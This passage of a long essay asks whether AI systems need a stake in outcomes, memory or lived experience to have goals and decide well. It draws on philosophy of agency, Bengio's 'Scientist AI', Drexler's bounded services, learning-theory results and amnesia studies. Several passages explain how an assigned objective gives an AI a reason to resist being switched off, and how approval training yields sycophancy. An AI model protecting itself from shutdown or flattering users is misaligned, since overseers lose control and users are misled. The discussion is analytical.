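But a system with no stake can still be partial. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model to imitate human writing plausibly passes on human drives, and that training it on people's approval rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. One result is sycophancy, in which a model gives users unwarranted agreement even though it has nothing to gain from doing so.

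Smith's spectator also has a capacity for sympathy, which the model may lack. He judges by imagining himself in another person's place and feeling some part of what that person feels. He has no stake in the case before him, but he can draw on a lifetime of things that have mattered to him.

Through sympathy, the spectator learns how bad a flood is for the people in it and comes to care about them. He could also learn how bad it is from what people say about floods and what they give up to avoid them, just as a judge who has never lost a home relies on testimony. A good spectator may need to care, but someone can rank outcomes correctly without caring. Smith also thought that sympathy needed correction, because people sympathise more readily with the rich than with the poor. The argument that other sources can replace sympathy is weakest for harms that nobody has yet lived through or described.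 A person can imagine those by analogy with her own pains, while a model would have to extrapolate from other people's accounts.

### Goals from a history that nobody remembers

The bacterium that swims towards useless chemicals gets its aims from its ancestors' successes. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan built a general theory on facts like this one in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her theory, a trait's function is whatever its earlier versions did that explains why the trait still exists. She applied the idea to meaning as well. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. A slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms, because the occasions of real danger explain why beavers still slap and dive, whether or not any beaver remembers those occasions.

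Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, gave learning the role that natural selection has in Millikan's theory. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates Dretske's view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and because of that correlation the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and pecking is an action.

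Butlin thinks that this test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output the label "panda" when its internal activity matched the pattern that goes with pandas, but it pursues no goals. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, and its training supplied the right answer every time. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system receives only a reward for its last action and information about its current situation, which that action helped to bring about. To do well over a whole episode, it has to learn actions that lead to reward later. Butlin holds that a system has goals only if it acquired its behaviour through a process sensitive to such delayed effects.

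One method, Q-learning, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates an error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here *R* is the reward the system has just received, *Q(s′, a′)* is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. The system then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the corrected value.

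Suppose a gate controller learns from simulated storms. Releasing water early loses it 1 point. Catching the flood in the half-empty reservoir then earns 10 points and ends the episode. All estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and the controller corrects half of each error. After the first storm, its estimate for releasing is −0.5 and its estimate for catching the flood is 5. When it releases water in the second storm, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5) = 4, so the estimate for releasing rises to 1.5. Releasing water early looks like a mistake after one storm but worthwhile after two, because credit for catching the flood has passed back to the earlier decision.

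The number 1.5 contains no record of either storm. The controller opens its gates because of how past releases turned out, but it has no memory of them. Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after engineers freeze it, because the same history still explains what it does. Butlin adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that learners that search ahead through a model of their surroundings may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

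Language models trained only to predict text fail Butlin's test, because in training their outputs never affect their later inputs. The second stage of training, on reward, can change this. A model that learns by attempting long tasks sees the results of its own earlier steps and is scored on the whole attempt. Such a model could have goals by Butlin's test, although the test can't be used to identify them. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against assuming that reward training produces an agent, and recommends calling the trained system a "policy", a more neutral word.

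A critic will say that none of these outcomes was ever good or bad for the controller, since points don't feed it as pellets feed the bird. But animal learning doesn't always depend on such a benefit. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats will learn to work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. The rats presumably liked the taste, so the experiment shows that learning can occur without nourishment, but not that it can occur without feeling. Butlin's theory requires neither, but it defines a goal modestly, as a standard by which the system's actions succeed or fail. The critic can accept that the controller has goals in this sense and still say that it doesn't care about them.

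A system's history also makes no difference to its present performance. Engineers could train a second controller to copy the first one's choices from labelled examples. The copy would open the same gates at the same times, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own learning was insensitive to delayed effects. Butlin says the same of "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp and has no past. The theory is about whose behaviour has a goal, and it doesn't help the water company choose between the controllers.

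Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, say that an agent's behaviour must draw on its "accessible history", which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables meets this condition, but a Mars rover doesn't, because people prescribe what it does. They deny that the language models of 2024 were agents, but they don't require life or consciousness. They suggest that an existing design for language-model agents, combined with modules for carrying out tasks, might be enough. So even on this stricter view, engineers might be able to add what those models lacked.

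### Belief and desire as roles

The philosopher Christian List does not require that history. In *Can AI systems have free will?* he defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and pairs them with the undemanding definition of desire already given. A system has beliefs and desires if its internal states play the right functional roles. We have reason to ascribe them when doing so helps us understand the system's behaviour better. List takes this test from Daniel Dennett, but he treats passing it as evidence that the beliefs and desires are real, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence for gravity.

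The test excludes thermostats, because a mechanical explanation is simpler than saying that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, and works just as well. List says the same of a basic chess program. He doesn't think it matters that many systems act only when prompted, since a hibernating animal is an agent whose agency is temporarily dormant.

Critics reply that a language model can write like someone with beliefs and aims without having any, because people with beliefs and aims wrote its training text. It may be what Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) called a "stochastic parrot", and its inconsistent answers to different prompts suggest that it has no settled beliefs.

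List answers with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Someone planning a journey from Prague to Toronto does better with accurate beliefs about the world, and a system that has to predict text about such problems may do better with an accurate internal map. Training for prediction could therefore produce beliefs as a by-product, and whether it has is largely an empirical question. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models had internal representations of places and dates that were robust to changes in prompt wording.

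That finding is better evidence of beliefs than of desires. An intervention would be better evidence of a goal. List counts a state as the cause of an action if the action wouldn't have happened without the state, and would also happen with it in similar circumstances. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Zare discusses come close to such a test, since altering the model's representations of emotion changed what it did. An actor stops behaving like the character when the performance ends. If a supposed imitation of wanting guides behaviour everywhere, including in situations unlike anything in the training text, calling it imitation no longer explains much.

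This argument sometimes conflicts with the one from history. A functionalist has to say that the copied gate controller has whatever goals the original has, while Butlin says it has none. Someone who wants to argue that machines have goals can't rely on both arguments in every case.

Neither argument shows that a system's goals are its own in the stronger sense many critics have in mind. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes a functional test for moral goals, which requires a system to derive its own principles, intend to follow them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu thinks current language models fail, but the test doesn't require consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that revising one's ultimate goals in light of values does require consciousness and emotions such as resentment. If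 the critique is right, machines lack strong free will. A system could still rank floods and shortages by goals it can't revise, as the pump agents did.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to leave stake out of AI systems because he considers it dangerous. Even if nobody gives a system a wish to survive, an assigned objective can give it a reason to protect itself, since an agent told to keep the town dry can't do so after someone switches it off. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary because a goal requires it. Aristotle's example was a saw, which has to be made of iron if it is to cut.

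*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no persistent goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation. It would use a model of the world to answer each question with a probability, and carry nothing over to the next. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, compares it to an ideal scientist who has learned the laws of nature and has no preference about how things turn out.

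The later paper by Bengio and colleagues explains how training could avoid giving a system a stake in outcomes. Developers train the central component, the Predictor, on a fixed dataset. They never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after someone used its predictions. If a flood forecast led the company to open the gates and saved the town, that success would not count in the Predictor's favour. Developers could still add the storm to a larger dataset for a later round of training, but the new version would treat it as one more fact to explain.

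Developers would also label the training text so that the Predictor doesn't just learn to talk like people. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The data record that the company made the statement, and the Predictor separately uses all the evidence to assign a probability that the product is safe.

To advise on the reservoir, software around the Predictor would ask how likely the river road is to flood if the company opens gate 2 at noon, and then ask again with the gate shut. It could also ask what would happen if the company published the forecast, since a warning may change what people do. Before releasing an answer, the software compares the probability of harm if it answers, *p₁*, with the probability of harm if it stays silent, *p₀*. It withholds the answer if

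$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where *α* is a limit that people set. If answering would raise the risk from 1 to 5 percent, the left side is about 1.65 in natural logarithms, so a limit of 1 would block the answer.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model how one's possible actions would turn out. By that definition, even this Predictor would be an agent, because it can forecast the effects of its own answers. But it would be strange to call something an agent if it foresaw all these effects and was not disposed to bring about any of them. Butlin's account handles the case better, because on that account agency depends on whether training selected the outputs for their later effects.

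Bengio and colleagues also offer a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group possible Predictors by how well they fit the data. The probability of getting a dangerous one is then at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the share by a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Those figures are invented. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but doesn't measure them, and it specifies the labelling of the data only as a set of requirements, without a finished algorithm. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more sceptical, calling the plan "not doable" and suggesting that enough intelligence can easily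 bring goals and the means to act along with it.

A simpler worry is that someone will deliberately turn the Predictor into an agent. An engineer could write a short program that queries it about every gate setting, picks the one with the lowest chance of a flood, and sends the order. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this, and they intend the Predictor to be used inside agents to check their actions. This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes the design will make AI safe, but it isn't an objection to separability, because the program does the valuing and acting while the Predictor still has no stake in the outcome.

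### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how companies develop software. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that very capable AI could consist of many services rather than a single agent with plans for the world. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources, and some would help to develop new services. One service might forecast the rain over the reservoir, another might calculate the height of the river, a third might propose gate schedules, and a fourth might criticise them. People would then choose a schedule. The flood-forecasting system *Community HydroAgent* already divides its work in roughly this way.

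Drexler's services have assigned objectives, so he leaves out less than Bengio does. They lack an open-ended goal that outlasts the task, so they have no reason to protect themselves between tasks. Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. Developers can collect results from thousands of uses and use them to train a better version, even though the version advising the company tonight learns nothing.

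Gwern Branwen had already set out the main objection in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). It argues that the market will turn tools into agents, because customers who have to approve every step will lose to competitors whose software acts by itself. This has held up well as a prediction about business, and LawZero itself describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. Drexler could answer that people can also build agents for bounded tasks, and that customers can want software that acts without wanting it to have a stake in its own future.

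Branwen's essay also argues that an agent should learn faster than a tool that waits for data, because the agent can choose what to look at, what to compute and which experiment to run. A forecaster who can order a new gauge for an unmeasured stream, or open a gate slightly to see how the river responds, will learn things that aren't in the old records. This advantage comes from acting and requires neither a stake nor a memory of having acted. A service with no stake in the river could propose the gauge, and the company could install it.

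## What learning theory proves about memory and experience

A forecaster who opens a gate slightly to see how the river responds must keep the result for the test to be useful. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems improve with data, can specify exactly what the forecaster must keep. Its proofs concern simplified problems with known rules, so they don't show what every real task needs. For those simplified problems, they can show that every system needs a certain piece of information.

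### The tiger problem

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, studied agents that cannot observe everything they need to know. One of their examples is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot chose each move from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in all of those corridors. Some randomness would help it escape loops, but it must use information about where it has been to find its way reliably.

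In their tiger problem, for example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At each turn it can open a door or listen. If it listens, it loses 1 point and hears which side the tiger is on, with 85 percent accuracy. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. After the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

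Opening a door without listening is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 points on average. Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$$

so the agent should listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door is now worth about 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7 points.

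In this problem, an agent needs some memory of earlier sounds to act well. An agent that can respond only to its latest sound is always in the position of someone who has heard the tiger once, so opening a door is worth −6.5 points at best. It should therefore never open a door, and it will lose a point every turn. An agent with a memory can follow the rule that Kaelbling and colleagues found to be optimal, which is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. That takes about 2.7 turns of listening on average, and each game earns about 4 points on average.

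### One number is enough

The agent has to remember very little. Kaelbling and colleagues give it a belief state, which is a probability for each situation it might be in, and update this after every action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\, \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here *b(s)* is the old probability of situation *s*, *T* is the probability that action *a* turns *s* into *s′*, and *O* is the probability of observing *o* in *s′*. Dividing by *P* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the past, which means that once the agent has it, no further detail about what happened would improve its decision.

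In the tiger problem the belief state depends only on *k*, the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right:

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + (0.15/0.85)^{k}}$$

An agent that has heard left, left and one that has heard left, right, left, left both have *k* = 2, and both should open the right-hand door. Kaelbling and colleagues also found that the agent doesn't need to calculate probabilities. It can move a marker one place on a small diagram after each sound and take the action shown at that place.

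A decision-maker can use a value of *k* that someone else wrote down. If a night watchman has listened at the doors and left a note that *k* is 2, a newcomer who trusts him should open the right-hand door at once, although she has no episodic memory of hearing anything. The same reading on tonight's rain gauge means a higher river after a wet month than after a dry one, because soaked ground absorbs less. The water company's model can likewise allow for this if its context window includes a figure for soil moisture, even if nobody was running the model last month.

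An outdated record can also do harm. Opening a door moves the tiger, so the agent should reset its count to zero. An agent that kept the old count would open another door immediately and meet the tiger half the time.

Some problems require an agent to remember more than one number. If listening is only 65 percent accurate, the agent should act only after hearing the tiger five more times on one side than on the other, so it has to count higher. Kaelbling and colleagues note that there is no known general limit on how much an agent may have to store.

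The belief state is also sufficient only if the agent has the right model of the problem. An agent that doesn't know how good its hearing is should draw different conclusions from hearing "left, left" than from hearing "left, right, left, left", because contradictory sounds suggest poor hearing. If the agent's model leaves something out, such as the tiger sometimes changing rooms, the agent may need the full sequence of sounds to discover the omission. This is another reason not to consolidate all of a reservoir's records into short lessons.

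### Copying an expert

Imitation learning trains a system on recordings of an expert's actions, such as a skilled driver's steering. In the simplest version, the system learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation and then takes the actions it predicts. A system that learns to predict human text and then writes text is using the same method.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small copying errors can compound. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each of which can cost between 0 and 1, and that in the situations the expert meets, the learner picks a different action with probability *ε*. The learner's total cost *J(π)* then satisfies

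$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J(π\*)* is the expert's cost. One factor of *T* is there because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake. The other is there because a mistake can put it where the expert never went, and from then on it may get every remaining step wrong. A good driver never drifts onto the verge, so recordings of good driving contain no lesson on getting off it. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost can be as high as 10 on a task of 100 steps and 40 on a task of 200. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the cost really does grow this fast.

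Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy drive and have the expert mark, for every situation it gets into, what the expert would have done there. They add these corrections to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. At the end they keep the policy that does best in a test. For a policy with error rate *ε* in the situations it gets into itself, the bound becomes

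$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 5, the extra cost in the example above is at most 0.5 on 100 steps and 1 on 200. The growth is linear as long as the expert can recover from mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. A driver can steer back onto the road, but nobody can put released water back behind a dam.

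DAgger supports the idea that a system must learn from its own experience more than any other result in this area does. The learner's own path matters because it contains the situations it will face again, but the learner doesn't have to remember taking that path. The engineers keep the data, and the final policy has no record of earlier policies' crashes. A second car with the same tendency to drift could have supplied the same situations, and the corrections always come from someone else.

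### When copying is enough

For more than a decade, many researchers took the squared bound to mean that copying from recordings alone was a poor way to learn long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this depends on how the learner is trained. The older analysis had the learner minimise its number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by −log *p* when it gave the expert's action probability *p*. This is also the loss that developers use to train language models on text. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the reward that the learner loses compared with the expert is then at most

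$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the most reward that the whole task can bring, *|Π|* is the number of policies the learner chooses between, and *n* is the number of recordings. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a thousand policies, a thousand recordings and *δ* = 0.05, the learner loses at most about 8.5 percent of *R*, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can bring up to one point, *R* grows with the length of the task, and so does the loss, but only in proportion.

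The proof compares whole runs rather than single steps. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whether we follow the expert or the learner. If that chance is small on the expert's runs, it is also small on the learner's, and even a run that goes completely wrong can lose no more than *R*. The older bound still holds when we know only the learner's error rate per step.

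The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one of the learner's possible policies matches the expert exactly, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length, and corrections along the way don't remove that problem in general. If the learner has separate parameters for each step, DAgger keeps its advantage.

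Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training networks to copy expert networks. In a simulated walking task and in the Atari game *BeamRider*, making the task longer did not noticeably increase the loss. In a task where the learner had to close brackets in the right order, longer sequences increased the loss. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex and so harder to copy.

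They still expect interaction to help in practice, and they constructed cases where it helps enormously. In one, a situation that the expert never visits would reveal which of two policies the expert is following. Recordings of the expert never include that situation, but a learner that goes there on purpose can copy the expert perfectly after a few attempts. They call this example somewhat contrived, but a forecaster who opens a gate as a test does much the same thing.

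A learner's own mistakes are sometimes valuable training material, but they can be unnecessary when the learner can match the expert exactly. Real tasks often don't meet this condition, and a common reason is that the expert has information the learner lacks.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Suppose a model learns to run a dam from the logs of engineers who watched a rain radar, but the logs omit the radar readings. In the logs, storms often follow early releases because the engineers opened the gates when they saw a storm coming. If the model opens the gates on a guess, it then treats its own logged release as evidence of a storm and predicts one. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

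In one example, there are five slot machines. One pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model learns from records of the expert's plays and payouts, which do not name the best machine. The model should treat each of the expert's plays as evidence about which machine is best, because the expert is six times as likely to play a given machine if it is the best one as if it isn't.

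Then the model plays by itself. It begins with a probability of 20 percent for each machine, happens to choose machine 3, and wins nothing. That loss is evidence against machine 3, whose probability should fall to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

But if the model reads its own choice as though the expert had made it, the calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} \approx 0.33$$

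The model has lost, but its confidence in machine 3 has risen from 20 to 33 percent. A second loss on the same machine raises it to 50 percent, and a third to 67 percent.

The fix is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which are changes imposed on the world from outside the process that produced the data. For a hidden fact *θ* (here, which machine is best), an action *a* and an outcome *o*, the two ways of updating are

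$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The term *P(a | θ)*, which represents the evidence about *θ* in the expert's choice, drops out of the lower formula because the model chooses without access to *θ*, so its own choice provides no evidence about *θ*. The model can learn only from the results of its actions. In three sample runs of twenty plays each with the faulty method, the model settled on a wrong machine twice. In one of those two runs, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. With interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

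Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. People often check a claim before stating it as fact, so when the training text states a claim as fact, that is evidence the claim is true. If a model guesses what is on a restaurant's menu, the guess enters its context window, and the model may then treat it as evidence about the menu.

Correcting self-delusion in training takes more than extra data. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose an action, then having an expert who knows the hidden fact reveal what they would have done. The model is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's action, while its own action stays in the record. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas self-delusion persists however powerful the model is and however many recordings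 it has. Ortega and colleagues left open how to remove self-delusion using recordings alone.

Self-delusion does no harm if there is no hidden fact, or if the observations soon reveal it, as a radar image in the log would. It should also be weaker in models further trained on reward, because that training uses the results of actions the model took without access to the expert's information. The argument therefore applies most directly to models trained only to predict text.

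A system that fails Zare's test of distinguishing events it caused from events it only read about can suffer from self-delusion. This distinction is the only thing like a memory of events as one's own that the mathematics requires. An engineer can supply it with a label in the agent's memory showing that the model, not a human operator, opened gate 2. Ortega and colleagues compare this with the copy of each movement command that the human brain is thought to send to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. The copy marks a movement as a person's own without requiring them to remember making it.

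### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits patterns in data cannot reason about actions and experiments, whatever objective its designers give it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested a way around this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asking whether an agent could learn to carry out new experiments by reading about other people's.

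Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, whose causal links change in every episode. The agent has five turns to experiment by setting a variable to a high or low value and observing the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and has to choose which variable to set. The agent took no actions during training and learned only by predicting the next action in recordings of an expert who tested every variable and then used the results.

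D never affected E in the training episodes, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agent on episodes in which E depended mainly on D or on a causal chain through D. The agent experimented, found the link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent tested only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

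This works because the agent learned a procedure that applies to links it has never encountered. Its weights were frozen before the test, and it had no memory of the training episodes as events. But it needed to remember the results of the experiments it had just run, and Lampinen and colleagues gave it a working memory long enough to hold a whole episode. The tiger problem also requires this kind of memory.

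Explanations mattered more in a harder task. The agent saw objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, and had to find out which feature determined the reward. It could change one feature of an object, pick up the object that now stood out, and see whether doing so earned a reward. During training it also had to predict verbal explanations of the results, such as that shape determined the reward. Agents trained without the explanations learned less readily.

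Explanations could even determine which feature agents used when the rewards didn't indicate which one mattered. In another set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

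Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They showed it four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two, then tested it on cases where a third feature mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. They had chosen examples that worked well for the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with good examples but gives little evidence of how it would do with ordinary ones.

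These results are compatible with self-delusion, because the expert acted on experimental results that were also in the recordings, and so used no information that the learner lacked. The dam engineers, by contrast, used radar that was missing from their logs. A textbook that includes what scientists saw as well as what they did is therefore much safer to learn from than one that lists only their actions.

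Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, that few experiments were possible, and that the agents had the right inputs and outputs for the task built in. They expect training that includes acting to produce more robust strategies, and they cite evidence that people, animals and artificial agents can learn better by acting than by watching. In one of the animal studies, from 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a small arena, and its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the walking kittens learned to use their sight normally to guide their paws.

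The kittens in the baskets had plenty of visual experience but no feedback on their own movements. This is good evidence that a kitten has to act to learn this skill. But an agent whose training data include another agent's movement commands and their results has information the carried kittens never received, so the experiment doesn't show that such an agent must fail.

### Where a stake would enter the mathematics

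As in the reservoir case, changing one payoff can change the best action. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 10 points instead of 100, the agent could stop listening sooner. But multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change the best rule. The agent needs payoffs in the right proportions, and the proof holds whether or not losing a point hurts the agent.

An agent's score can include the value of survival. Suppose a tiger kills an agent, so the agent loses the reward it would have earned in later games. A second agent survives the tiger but receives a penalty equal to that loss. Every action has the same expected value for both agents, so the same policy is best for both, although only the first has an endogenous stake. The right penalty may be hard to set in practice, and some researchers instead derive an artificial learner's reward from its own internal needs.

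Imitation learning does not require the learner to see a score. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) noted that earlier interactive methods "neither require nor benefit from information about the cost of actions", and developed a method that uses this information. Foster and colleagues later proved that such information can help a great deal in some problems, provided that the learner also acts during training. A learner that knows how bad each alternative would be can ignore the expert's harmless habits and concentrate on the choices that matter. This advantage of outcome feedback doesn't depend on whether the learner or someone else bears the consequences.

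An enactivist can object that the mathematicians did the hard part in advance by listing the doors, the sounds and the payoffs. This objection fits Jaeger's distinction between small and large worlds, because the theorems assume a set of possible situations and some standard of success. They therefore can't show that a system with nothing at stake would work these out for itself. They do refute the more specific claim that a system must have lived through events to use information from them, since the newcomer needs only the watchman's note.

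The theorems also describe the best use of a record, which a real system may not achieve. A language model can have the right count in its context window, correctly state which door is safe, and still open the other one.

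## Evidence from people with brain injuries

Some people with damage to the front of the brain can say which choice is bad and still keep choosing it, much like a model that correctly identifies the safe option but selects another. Other people who have lost all memory of their own past still make ordinary decisions about money. Such injuries are informative because they can separate abilities that healthy people use together.

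### K.C. and later rewards

K.C. was about 30 when a motorcycle accident in the early 1980s damaged the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. People need the hippocampus to form and relive memories of events. After the accident, K.C. could not recall any experience from his life or imagine his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said that he didn't know and that his mind was "blank". He compared it to having someone tell him to find a chair in an empty room.

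Most of his general knowledge survived. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports that he knew he had visited New Orleans during college and that his brother had died. He could also explain that nobody can change the past.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed in 2008 that imagining the future helps people resist immediate rewards. If so, K.C. should have been unusually impatient. Kwan, Craver, Boyer and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* by measuring his delay discounting, which is how quickly a reward loses value for someone as the wait for it gets longer.

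A typical test asks a person to choose between $50 now and $100 in a year. If she prefers to wait, the next offer is $75 now or $100 in a year. If she takes the $75, the offer after that falls to about $62. A few more choices narrow it down to the sum that she finds exactly as good as $100 in a year. A common formula for the result is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where *V* is what the reward is worth to her now, *A* is its amount, *D* is the delay and *k* is her discount rate. If she settles on $60, then *k* is about 0.67 per year, and the formula predicts that $100 in three years is worth about $33 to her today. A more impatient person has a higher *k*.

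K.C.'s discount rate was within the range of healthy people, and his choices were as consistent as theirs. He was willing to wait if the later reward was big enough, yet he couldn't explain why or imagine what he would do with the money. Craver and colleagues point out that his choices fit neither someone trapped in the present, who should have taken the early money, nor someone with no sense of time, who should have ignored the delay and always taken the larger sum.

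Later studies found the same in other patients. Craver and colleagues summarise a group study from 2013 in which three more people with amnesia discounted future rewards like healthy people. Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, compared K.C. and five other patients with 20 healthy people, using rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays from one week to ten years. All six patients scored between 0.66 standard deviations below the healthy average and 0.84 above it. They also made normal choices between a sure sum and a stated chance of a larger one. One patient said he had estimated inflation and interest, which he knew about from his old profession. Most of the others, including K.C., said they had gone with a gut feeling.

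These patients could also take account of unpleasant waits. People usually discount losses less than gains, and one explanation is that they dread a loss while they wait for it. Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024), in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, asked six people with amnesia and 14 healthy people to choose between losing money now and losing $100 later. Some of the immediate losses were as high as $150, so people could choose to lose more to avoid the wait. The difference between how much people discounted losses and gains was about as large in the patients as in the healthy group. Patt and colleagues suggest that people can use general knowledge about themselves, such as knowing that they hate waiting for a bill, without picturing the wait.

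### Regret and the Allais paradox

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1982 that people often prefer a sure gain to a better gamble because they anticipate how much they would regret losing. *An Allais Paradox Without Mental Time Travel* (Craver, Cova and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea on K.C. and 12 healthy people.

One of their questions offered a certain $10,000 or a 90 percent chance of $15,000. A matching question offered a 10 percent chance of $10,000 or a 9 percent chance of $15,000. Many people take the $10,000 when it is certain but go for the $15,000 when both prizes are unlikely. Expected-utility theory rules out this switch, because the matching question only divides both probabilities by ten. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, then

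$$U(10{,}000) > 0.9\,U(15{,}000) \;\Rightarrow\; 0.1\,U(10{,}000) > 0.09\,U(15{,}000)$$

The switch is a version of a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. K.C. made it too, which he shouldn't have done if it comes from imagining future regret. He took the safer gain in 11 of 12 choices when it was certain, but in only 6 of 12 when both gains were unlikely. The healthy group's rate fell by almost exactly the same amount, from 83 to 42 percent. K.C. also resembled the group when the choices involved losses.

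K.C. understood regret, which he described as wishing you hadn't done something, but he said that he had no regrets himself and simply went for the money. Craver and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people give probabilities the wrong weight, treating a certain gain as much better than a nearly certain one. K.C. made the same mistake as other people, so losing his episodic memory had not made his choices consistent.

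### Learning the terms from experience

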